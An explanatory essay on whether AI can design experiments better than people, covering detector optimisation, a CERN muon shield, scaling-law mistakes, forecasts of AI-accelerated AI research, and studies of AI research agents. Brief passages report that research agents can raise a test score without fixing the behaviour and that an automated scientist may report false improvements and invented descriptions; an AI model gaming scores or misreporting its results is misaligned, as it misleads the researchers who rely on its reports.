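*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; later published in *Physical Review X*) describes a program called Urania that searches for new detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, before anyone chooses a distance or a reflectivity. Urania starts from a grid full of optical parts and treats every property of every part as an adjustable number, so it doesn't have to test the layouts one by one. A mirror whose transparency rises to 100%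 has in effect been removed. Urania can therefore choose a layout by adjusting up to several hundred numbers, and it can estimate which small changes would improve the score.

The simulator is Finesse, an established program for this kind of instrument. The score rewards sensitivity to gravitational waves across a chosen range of frequencies, and penalises designs that send too much laser power through a mirror or into a light detector. The researchers measured sensitivity at 100 frequencies in each range, because with fewer, the search found useless designs that were sensitive only at the exact frequencies checked. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or about 170 years on a single processor.

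For comparison, the researchers used LIGO Voyager, a human design for a future upgrade. They also retuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so that a new design could win only if its layout was better. The table gives the largest gain in sensitivity within each range:

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Better designs found | Gain over Voyager | Gain over retuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
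| General use | 20–5,000 | 7 | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

The paper gives the total as 50, but these counts add up to 59. Much of the apparent gain for early black holes seems to come from retuning the existing layout, because the factor falls from 9.5 to 2.2 when Voyager is also tuned for them.

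A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect events twice as far away in every direction, so it covers eight times the volume and should record about eight times as many events. Averaged over its whole range, the best neutron star design is 4.1 times as sensitive as retuned Voyager, and Krenn and colleagues calculate that it could record 68.7 times as many events. The best supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive on average and could record 3.8 times as many events.

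These large numbers come from a main comparison that includes quantum noise and laser noise, but not the thermal noise from vibrations in the mirror coatings. The researchers checked their simplified designs for thermal noise, found it unacceptably high in some, and had to repeat the optimisation with longer minimum distances between mirrors. The general-purpose design gains most at low frequencies, where it would need better coatings to get the full benefit. Simplifying the neutron star design also halved its sensitivity. If that loss is even across the frequency range, the 69-fold gain in events falls to about ninefold.

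Nobody has built any of the new layouts, according to *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Caltech Experimental Gravity, the group that worked with Krenn. The page suggests testing the main physics of one design in a 40-metre laboratory at Caltech. Some beam splitters would need reflectivities accurate to about 0.1%, and the noise model still omits several sources, including mirror suspension. Many of the program's tricks are also still completely alien to the researchers, according to *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from Krenn's institute, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light.

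Rana Adhikari, who once led the team that optimised LIGO's design, gives a more modest estimate for the existing observatories. He told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known one of the program's ideas, an extra three-kilometre ring in which the light circulates before it reaches the detector. That puts LIGO's design efficiency at no more than about 0.9 for sensitivity, and at most 0.66 to 0.75 for the number of events, because the volume of space LIGO can survey depends on the cube of its sensitivity. These figures probably represent human design at its best, since thousands of people had worked on the instrument for decades.

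Adhikari's team thinks the ring relies on principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. Since the knowledge was available, it is fair to count the missing 10 to 15% as a shortfall in design.

### A shield against unwanted particles

Particle physicists still design detectors mainly through long cycles of simulation and expert trial and error, according to Serra's *Artificial Intelligence in Instrument Design*. One of the earliest exceptions was the shield for SHiP (Search for Hidden Particles), an experiment at the European laboratory CERN that will fire protons into a target and look for rare new particles. Each burst of protons also produces about 10¹¹ muons, common particles that would swamp the detector. A row of magnets has to deflect all but about one in a million of them without being too heavy or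 expensive.

Kurbatov, Ratnikov and Ursov (2024), in *Multi-parameter detector optimization*, had to redesign the shield when its maximum length fell from 35 metres to 30. Shrinking every magnet in proportion let through four times as many muons. A better manual solution kept the first three magnets as they were and shortened only the last three. The researchers then used Bayesian optimisation to adjust 42 numbers that set the shape of six magnets:

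| Shield | Muon tracks per second |
|---|---|
| Adapted by hand | 160,000 |
| Optimised by computer | 65,000 |

The optimised shield lets through about 2.5 times fewer muons at nearly the same weight. To balance the two goals, the researchers multiplied a factor for muons by a factor for mass:

mass factor = 1 + e^(10(*M* − *M\**)/*M\**)

*M* is the shield's mass and *M\** is a reference mass. The mass factor is 2 for a shield at the reference mass and about 3.7 for one 10% heavier, so the heavier shield must cut the muon factor by nearly half to score equally well. The computer can't determine whether this is the right trade-off between steel and muons, because that depends on the experiment's budget and aims.

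The hand-adapted shield was a quick repair to an older design that itself came from an optimisation, so the comparison isn't purely between human and machine. Both muon rates come from simulation. Filatov reports in a talk that an earlier round, which had a different goal, produced a shield 25% lighter than the baseline. *The SHiP experiment at the proposed CERN SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2021) gives the shield's weight as about 1,400 tonnes, and 25% of that would be 350 tonnes.

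The search was also harder than the chemists' game, which had only five variables. With the usual statistical model, Bayesian optimisation needed 900 simulated shields before it did better than random choice, and it ran out of computer memory at about 1,800. Models designed for many variables found promising shapes after about 200 shields and let the search continue to 5,000, more than any laboratory could build.

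*Global Optimisation of Black-Box Functions with Generative Models in the Wasserstein Space* (2024) reports that SHiP approved for construction a shield designed by Bayesian optimisation. In the same paper, a different search method reached almost identical performance within 300 steps. Because two unrelated methods reached about the same level, there may be little left to gain from these magnet shapes. A new kind of magnet could still do better, and SHiP has since adopted a custom design called the Tuned Return Yoke, described in *The detector system of the SHiP/NA67 experiment at CERN* (2026).

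Gains this large are unusual in particle physics. *On the Utility Function of Experiments in Fundamental Science* (2025) says that researchers normally have to work hard for an improvement of 10 or 20%. It describes a muon-scattering experiment in which better layouts gave a factor of two, and suggests that other experiments could gain as much at little extra cost. But it notes that this experiment had a single goal, which is rare. A detector that serves dozens of research groups has no obvious single measure of performance, and most of the argument may be about what to optimise.

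### Why the method doesn't transfer to biology

Krenn and colleagues expect their approach to work where there is a huge search space, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. Biology lacks such a simulator, though it has a huge search space and sometimes a well-defined objective, as when OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks tried to reduce the cost of making a protein.

The simulator has to be accurate as well as fast, because a search tends to pick designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose a program compares 10,000 equally good designs, and the simulator's prediction for each is off by a random error of typically 10%. The winning design will look nearly 40% better than the average, purely because of error. If the typical error is 0.1%, the false advantage is only about 0.4%. A larger search makes the problem worse, because the largest error tends to grow with the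 number of designs compared.

Physicists know precisely what a mirror or beam splitter does to light, and can calculate what a hundred of them will do together. Even so, leaving out thermal noise led Urania to designs that its creators had to change. Nobody can predict what a drug will do in a mouse nearly that accurately. Many of the relevant parts and interactions are unknown, and the known ones often behave differently in different types of cell.

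Some parts of biology have good predictive models. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold depended on decades of laboratory work costing about $20 billion, and that few fields have comparable data. A protein's shape also isn't enough to determine what the protein does in a cell. King's robot scientist could plan its yeast experiments because biologists had already mapped the pathway it was studying, which gave it a small simulator for that one problem.

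Without a simulator, a program has to test its proposals in the laboratory. GPT-5's search for a cheaper protein recipe took 36,000 real reactions, which was possible only because robots ran them. A search that needed 36,000 ageing mice would not be feasible. Programs could still help biologists by designing better instruments, since a microscope is an optical device that a computer can simulate. Krenn hopes to find new microscopes this way, but biologists would have to decide what to examine with them.

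## Choosing experiments in AI research

AI research comes closer than most sciences to the conditions that the sceptical argument depends on. Researchers can think of far more changes to a model than they can try, and a language model can suggest hundreds more in an afternoon. Each trial uses computing power, which is expensive and in demand elsewhere. But many small trials finish within hours, with no need to breed mice or wait for cells to grow, and a program can often score the result. If better judgement about experiments can speed up any science, AI research should be one of the first fields where the effect appears.

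The number of experiments AI laboratories can run is also growing fast, which makes the effect of judgement harder to see. Epoch AI, which tracks the AI industry, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That spending is rising about fourfold a year. Not all of this computing power goes into experiments, but a laboratory that runs four times as many experiments could make rapid progress without choosing them any better.

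### Searching for the best settings

Before training a model, a developer has to choose settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the model at each step. For years a common method was grid search, picking a few values for each setting and trying every combination.

In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that choosing combinations of settings at random usually works better than using a grid. Only a few settings matter much for a given problem, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Suppose there are five settings and only the learning rate matters. A grid with three values of each setting takes 243 trials but tests only three learning rates, while 243 random trials test 243 different ones. In their experiments with neural networks, random search found models at least as good as the grid's in a small fraction of the computing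 time. On a harder problem with 32 settings, random search did about as well as specialists who combined grids with manual adjustment on four of seven data sets, and better on one.

Random choice is itself far from the best method. In a public competition in 2020, teams wrote programs to tune standard machine-learning models within 128 trials. Ryan Turner and the other organisers reported in 2021 that the best entries, which relied largely on Bayesian optimisation, used trials more than 100 times as efficiently as random search. Like most tests of self-driving laboratories, the competition compared programs with random choice rather than with a skilled person. Still, the researchers who used grids were specialists in machine learning, and the first improvement on their method was simply to choose settings at random.

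### A mistake about scale

The largest training runs cost too much to repeat, so developers experiment on small models and extrapolate. One thing they need to know is how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, fitted formulas known as scaling laws to many small training runs, and concluded that most of any increase should go into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally:

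| With ten times the computing power | Model size | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 advice | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 2022 advice | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

DeepMind then tested the new advice on a full-sized model. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and had trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Chinchilla, the new model, had a quarter as many parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. It took about the same computing power to train and did better than Gopher on most tests.

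Hoffmann and his colleagues' formula implies that a well-balanced model could have predicted as well as Gopher with about a quarter of the computing power. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and his colleagues found that this formula fitted the underlying data poorly, and their corrected version implies that the model would have needed about half. Gopher's training run, one of the most expensive experiments of its time, therefore had a design efficiency somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5.

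Hoffmann and his colleagues blamed the design of the 2020 experiments. Developers normally lower the learning rate gradually over a training run so that the model settles, but the OpenAI team used the same schedule for runs of different lengths. A model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than one trained for the same time on a schedule of that length, so short runs looked less effective than they were. As a result, small budgets seemed to need small models trained for a long time, and the best amount of text seemed to rise only slowly with the budget.

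In 2024, Tomer Porian and his colleagues cast doubt on even this diagnosis. They reproduced the 2020 result and traced the disagreement to other causes. The OpenAI team had left the last layer out when counting its models' computation, given its small models too long a warm-up period, and not adjusted its training settings for models of different sizes. Changing the learning-rate schedule was not essential to resolving the disagreement. On either account, the OpenAI team had held something constant that should have varied with the size of the experiment. A few extra small runs could have exposed the problem before anyone trained a large model following the wrong advice.

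These cases are evidence against the claim that human experimental design is nearly optimal, but they are in the past, and human researchers found both errors without AI by running better experiments.

### Research taste as a multiplier

The most explicit attempt to put a number on researchers' judgement is AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. It splits the work into coding, which makes experiments faster to carry out, and research taste, which it defines as skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In suitable units, its two central formulas are:

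research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Software efficiency is the capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises. Taste multiplies everything else, so doubling it doubles the rate of progress at any given moment.

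Unlike taste, throughput combines coding labour with computing power, and neither can fully replace the other. Computing power therefore limits throughput even when coding labour is unlimited. With the model's default settings, ten times the computing power raises that limit only about 4.5 times. If a laboratory with unlimited coding labour went from median taste to the best human taste, it would gain as much as it would from about 7.5 times the computing power.

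The model gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, with taste rising by about half for each standard deviation between them. If the top researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment, the median researcher's design efficiency is at most 0.27, and it is lower still if a machine could do better than the top researcher. The assumption therefore contradicts the claim that human experimental design is near optimal, at least for the typical researcher.

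The average taste in a population with this spread is about 1.1. Replacing every researcher with an AI as good as the best human would therefore multiply progress by about 3.4. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the best researchers already set directions for their colleagues, and a simple average does not include this influence.

The evidence for the spread is thin. Support for the assumption that taste rises steadily with each standard deviation comes from a survey with 12 responses. In an article on the pay of star AI researchers, Epoch AI says it knows no good way to quantify a researcher's quality. Beyond the human range, the assumption is an extrapolation. It implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have a taste of around 50, but nobody knows whether experiments 50 times as valuable exist. The model does limit taste, so its simulations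 fall below this simple curve.

Taste affects the model's forecasts most after AI has automated coding. Better AI then has better taste, which speeds up further AI progress. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last. If each doubling also raises taste by 50%, the next one takes a third longer. If it raises taste by 150%, the next one takes 20% less time, and doublings keep getting faster. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity, because it needs neither extra computing power nor better coding.

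Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, prefers settings that give a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity. The median simulation takes five years to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Lifland's median estimate is two years, after allowing for things the model leaves out, such as the possibility that AI systems with abundant labour could move to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments.

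The length of this period depends heavily on how quickly taste improves as models get better, which nobody has measured well. The AI Futures Project says some of its parameters are intuitive guesses. When the group revised its method in 2025, it forecast automated coding about three to five years later than before, mostly because of changes in the modelling rather than new evidence.

One forecast implies that AI could transform AI research even if its taste in experiments never becomes superhuman. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not treat taste separately. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most of its simulations, research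 output rises 300 to 3,000 times by 2035.

### Where taste comes from

In the AI Futures model, an AI's taste depends on the computing power and software behind it. People learn taste mostly from experience, and critics of the model argue that AI will also have to learn it by running experiments. In that case, the rate at which AI can run experiments limits how fast its taste can improve, because better judgement requires new results, which require computing power. Taste also goes out of date. A researcher who knew in 2019 which changes helped a small model may misjudge which ones help a large model, so researchers have to relearn their judgement more often when the field moves faster.

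An AI can learn from other people's experiments. It can read more papers than any researcher, and a company could train it on years of internal records, including the failures that papers leave out. That could give it a large head start, though the advantage would fade as research moves beyond those records. Faster coding would also help people run more experiments and develop their own research taste sooner.

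Whether a model can acquire useful judgement from past results without running anything is a question that researchers can test directly.

### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could predict, from descriptions of two research ideas, which would do better on a set of standard tests. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its rules. The team took the ideas and their results from conference papers and compared only ideas tested in the same paper. The correct answer was the idea that won on most of the tests. Human checkers removed or repaired faulty examples, leaving 1,585 pairs.

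The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a program that searched for and summarised relevant papers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, and the search excluded later papers. Training raised accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, were right about half the time. That score slightly understates their ability, because each model saw every pair in both orders and had to give the same answer both times, so guessing independently each time would score only 25%.

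The researchers then recruited 25 specialists in language processing and gave them 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each:

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

The middle row overstates the experts' accuracy, because the researchers picked the best person on each topic after seeing the scores. The system still did better, but it beat the majority by only seven pairs, which could be due to chance in a sample this small. The first row matters more for human design, because it shows that five specialists together did no better than a coin toss, although most had published on the topic.

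As in the economists' survey, the experts had far less time than they would take over a real decision. The correct answers also come from papers whose authors usually wanted their own method to win, so a model could score well by always preferring the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not bias the system towards them. They accept that the system may still rely on clues they didn't think to test.

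A better check used unpublished ideas. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 such ideas, and 33 gave a clear result when compared with an existing method. The system predicted 21 of the 33 correctly, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

Predictions this accurate would help a laboratory choose experiments, even though they are far from perfect. Suppose a laboratory has 50 pairs of ideas and can test only one idea from each. If it picks at random, it will test the better idea 25 times on average. With 64% accuracy it will do so 32 times, and with 77% accuracy about 38 times. A prediction can't replace the trial, because it provides much less information. If the two ideas start out equally likely to win, a forecast that is right 64% of the time provides only about 0.06 bits of information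 about which is better, compared with one bit from a reliable trial.

The training results also bear on the objection about experience, because the system learned from other people's experiments and ran none of its own. It improved when trained only on records of which idea had won. When the team trained the model on its own written reasoning instead, accuracy stayed at about 48%. The older GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in 2021, improved only from 45% to about 54% with the same training. Its sense of which ideas work may have been out of date, though it is also a weaker model.

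*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small models trained on past results can match or beat frontier models at this kind of prediction. The paper covers only language processing and does not measure how much the predictions would improve a real research team's work.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

The unpublished ideas came from a project that compared ideas from people and AI. In its first stage, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reviewers judged the AI's ideas more novel than the human experts' ideas.

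Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then paid 43 researchers to carry some of the ideas out. Each received an idea at random within a topic of their choice, 19 from people and 24 from a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could change details such as the data set but not the central method. They spent about 100 hours on each project and wrote a short paper, which four or five other experts scored from 1 to 10 without knowing who had the idea:

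| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their advantage once people had tried them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up scoring slightly higher, but with only 43 projects the difference was not significant when the researchers counted each idea once. People also spent less time on the AI's ideas, about 94 hours on average compared with 113 for the human ones, which may have slightly lowered the AI ideas' scores.

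Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the fall in its scores is weak evidence about the ideas of current models. The result about the human judges is more lasting. Their scores before the projects were carried out were in most cases only weakly related to the scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting tended to be less exciting once complete. A funding panel that picked projects by the first set of scores would have chosen mostly AI ideas and gained nothing by it.

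This result and the experts' close-to-chance performance in the prediction test suggest that specialists are poor at ranking untested ideas in their own field. Poor rankings are easy to miss in ordinary research because nobody runs the experiments that a laboratory rejects.

### Copying the taste of experts

Answers to some questions in AI research cannot be scored quickly. A study of risks from future systems, for example, may have no correct answer to check against for years. For such questions, developers can only compare a model's judgement with that of experienced researchers.

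Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, did this for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers to score them. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other.

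Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Of the AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 scored 48% when it did little reasoning, so reasoning for longer seems to have helped. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question shown with it, despite instructions not to. The work comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so the company's researchers were testing its own models alongside competitors' models, though both did poorly overall.

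The 77% figure makes human taste look more consistent than it normally is, because the test keeps only the clearest cases. Before the discussion and filtering, researchers who scored the same proposals agreed on which was better 53% of the time. Unless the proposals were nearly equal in value, at least some of the researchers must have been choosing badly.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, worked on a much larger scale. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that AI models had derived from their papers, and 6,749 scientists returned about 25,000 sets of ratings. Existing AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a fairly small model trained on the ratings did better. In biology, it predicted which of two hypotheses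 a scientist would rate higher 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for the probability of being true and 62% for feasibility.

For comparison, the team calculated that two reviewers of conference papers prefer the same paper 61% of the time. The trained model therefore seems to agree with a scientist about as often as two reviewers agree with each other. The two figures come from different tasks and mostly different fields, so they can't show that the model is the better judge. The study also left out the main archive for AI research, because so much of it is already in models' training data.

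Matching experts and choosing good experiments are separate goals. A model that perfectly copied the specialists in the prediction test would score 48.9%. The scientists who rated hypotheses preferred ones that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A model trained to match their preferences would learn the same caution that made biomedical research inefficient as its fields matured. To build models that choose experiments better than experts do, developers need to train them on the results of experiments, as Wen and colleagues did.

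### Automated researchers

The most ambitious systems propose an idea, run the experiment, read the result and try again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. An agent could choose the training method and the data. It had to improve the model's scores on several public safety tests while keeping most of the model's general ability.

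The best methods reduced all ten problems significantly. They also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks matter because an agent that tries many methods can easily find one that raises a score without correcting the behaviour.

The study also compared the agents with six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap between a small model's original score and a perfect one. The methods the researchers proposed closed an average of 20%.

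The number of trials may account for much of this apparently large difference in judgement, since Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run. Suppose a group's proposals close 20% of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The best of 150 such proposals would close about 86%, even if nobody learned from one attempt to the next. As with GPT-5's protein recipe, a fair comparison would give people the same number of attempts. Anthropic could also score the agents on their first few ideas.

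Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The result could also mean that the starting point stops mattering after enough trials, as it largely did in the chemists' game.

Anthropic's own researchers and fellows conducted the study, which tests the company's models. Anthropic's copy of the paper has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title with "well-characterized" fits the evidence better, since the agents worked only on problems that already had a good test. Anthropic makes a similar claim about an earlier project in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, saying that its agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

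Rapid trial and error needs careful stopping rules, as clinical trials do. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe a system that changes a published method for up to 50 rounds, until a version scores higher than the original. If all 50 changes were worthless and each had a 5% chance of looking better by luck, the system would report a false improvement in 92% of such searches. Testing the winning version again on fresh data would catch most of these and would require only one more trial. Miyai and colleagues also warn about mistaken interpretations and invented descriptions in the system's papers.

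Research also includes much work that no benchmark measures. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capability, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Those tasks are broader than choosing experiments, so a model might fail them and still choose experiments well. But an agent that can't work to a professional standard will need a person to check its work, and that person's time then limits how many experiments a laboratory can use.

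So far, automated researchers have done best where each attempt takes little compute and a program can score the result. The deception experiments used a model with about two billion parameters, small enough to retrain more than 150 times. A training run the size of Gopher's can't be repeated that often, so the first choice of experiment has to be good. None of these studies has tested whether an AI would make that choice better than human researchers do.

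## How much of a design gain reaches the pace of discovery

Better design reduces the laboratory work needed to reach an answer. But a research project also includes reading, planning, analysis, writing and a lot of waiting, and a better experiment doesn't shorten all of these. The time saved depends on how much of the project's time the avoided laboratory work would have taken.

Amdahl's law gives the relation. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a fraction *p* of the total time becomes *N* times faster, then

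overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If one part of a project takes up a fraction *p* of the total time, speeding up that part can't make the whole project more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. In Blekhman's biomedical example, if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. If the same improvement applied to two-thirds of the project, the project would finish almost three times as fast. People therefore often disagree about how much AI will speed up science because they disagree about how much research time is spent thinking.

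### A three-year project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, give the example of a 36-month biomedical project, about the length of a PhD. Cognitive work takes 24 months, or two-thirds of the time, and laboratory work takes the other 12. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as tumour growth, that no machine can speed up.

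They assume that current AI could double the speed of both cognitive and laboratory work, and that a far more capable system could make cognitive work 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster. These factors come from 16 publications, many of which measured a single task. One system, for example, wrote a Wikipedia-style article in eight minutes, compared with 10 to 40 hours for a person.

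Doubling the speed of everything except the biological waiting cuts the project to 19.5 months. Thinking 100 times faster, with the laboratory work unchanged, cuts it to 12.2 months. If the laboratory work also becomes 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, three of which are biological waiting.

This calculation assumes that the project runs the same experiments as before, so it leaves out any improvement in their design. The next table adds such an improvement by combining the project with two assumptions about human design, a calculation that Hebenstreit and colleagues did not make. In the middle row, people are already near optimal, and perfect design would reduce the rounds of laboratory work by a factor of only 1.2. In the last row, better design cuts the rounds to a third.

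| Rounds of laboratory work | Thinking at today's speed | Thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 36 months | 12.2 months (2.9 times faster) |
| Reduced by a factor of 1.2 | 34 months (1.1 times faster) | 10.2 months (3.5 times faster) |
| Reduced to a third | 28 months (1.3 times faster) | 4.2 months (8.5 times faster) |

At today's speed of thinking, even a large improvement in design shortens the project by less than a quarter. Once thinking is fast, laboratory work makes up 98% of the remaining time, so better design shortens the project by nearly the same proportion as it shortens the laboratory work. Whether human design is near optimal therefore matters more as AI gets faster at everything else.

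The table assumes that laboratory time, including the biological waiting, is proportional to the number of rounds. This is reasonable if the three months of waiting come from about a dozen rounds that each need a week to grow cells. If the three months are instead a single wait for mice to age, fewer rounds won't shorten it, and the 4.2 months become 6.2. When each round has its own wait, better design can save time that faster robots can't. Cutting the rounds to a third would then reduce even the 3.6-month project to about 1.4 months.

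The 24 months of "cognitive" work also include ethics approval and publication, which consist largely of waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend about six hours on each review. If AI couldn't shorten six of the 24 months, thinking 100 times faster would cut the project to 18.2 months instead of 12.2. Also cutting the laboratory rounds to a third would bring it down to 10.2 months, which is 3.5 times as fast as today instead of 8.5 times.

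### Faster planning and better plans

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to judge these factors against projects they had led. The projects took 72 months on average, and cognitive tasks filled 73% of that time, close to the share in the example. All seven who answered the question about experiment design thought a 100-fold speed-up was an overestimate. Seven of the eight thought the same about hypothesis generation, and seven about the 25-fold speed-up of laboratory work.

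These answers concern how long it takes to design an experiment. The researchers did not rate how good AI's designs would be, so the survey is not evidence either way on whether human design is near optimal.

The exact speed of planning matters less than the assumption about design. If all the thinking in the 36-month project became only ten times faster, the project would take 14.4 months instead of 12.2. Switching between the two assumptions about design changes the project's length by nearly three times as much.

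### A laboratory with a waiting list

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes from start to finish, but the sceptical argument is about laboratories with more ideas than they can test, where the number of projects completed each year also matters.

Suppose an institute can run ten projects at the bench at once, always has others waiting, and needs 12 months of bench time for each. It completes ten projects a year, and faster thinking only makes the waiting list longer. If better design cuts the bench time to four months, the institute completes 30 a year. If human design was already nearly optimal and better design speeds up bench work by a factor of only 1.2, it completes 12. When laboratory capacity limits output, the pace of discovery rises by the full design gain, and faster thinking helps only if it leads to a better choice or design of projects.

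Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, an economics chapter, reach a similar result with a model of scientific productivity:

productivity = question generation × idea generation × design × testing

The third term is the chance that a test succeeds, and the fourth is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. In their example, a team looks for a molecule that binds to a faulty protein. If AI raises the chance of success per test from 1% to 3%, the team needs about 33 tests on average instead of 100. If robots also double the number of tests each scientist runs, productivity rises sixfold.

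Under Amdahl's law, a slow stage reduces the overall gain from improving other stages. That doesn't happen here because the model measures output per scientist and assumes the team has enough people to run every test it needs. A real team may instead be limited by a shortage of microscopes or patients.

There is some evidence that making predictions easier to obtain increases the demand for laboratory work. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived. The laboratories needed them to check and interpret its predictions of protein shapes.

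A laboratory can also increase its capacity directly. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman counts only one of the six parts of its platform, drug design, as AI. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and put veterinarians on standby.

### Many experiments at once, or one after another

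Running fewer experiments doesn't always take less time. With an adaptive design, a laboratory has to wait for each result before choosing the next test. If it runs many tests at once, it waits only once but chooses most of them with less information.

Suppose a toxicologist wants to know which of 1,000 narrow dose ranges contains the point where a chemical becomes toxic. Each test shows whether one dose is toxic, and each round takes a month however many tests it contains:

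| Rounds (months) | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

The design with the fewest tests takes the longest. If tests are expensive, the saving may be worth ten months, but a laboratory that can run 31 tests at once would do better to finish in two. Going from one round to two eliminates 94% of the tests, so most of the saving comes from waiting for results just once.

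Good design can sometimes avoid the trade-off. The geneticist looking for one faulty gene among 64 found it with six pooled tests, each chosen after the last. She could also run six pools at the same time. She would give each gene a different six-digit code of zeros and ones. The first pool would contain every gene whose first digit is one, the second pool every gene whose second digit is one, and so on. The six results would then give the six digits of the faulty gene's code. This works because there is exactly one faulty gene and the tests contain no errors. With two faulty genes the results would overlap, and she would probably need more pools or a second round.

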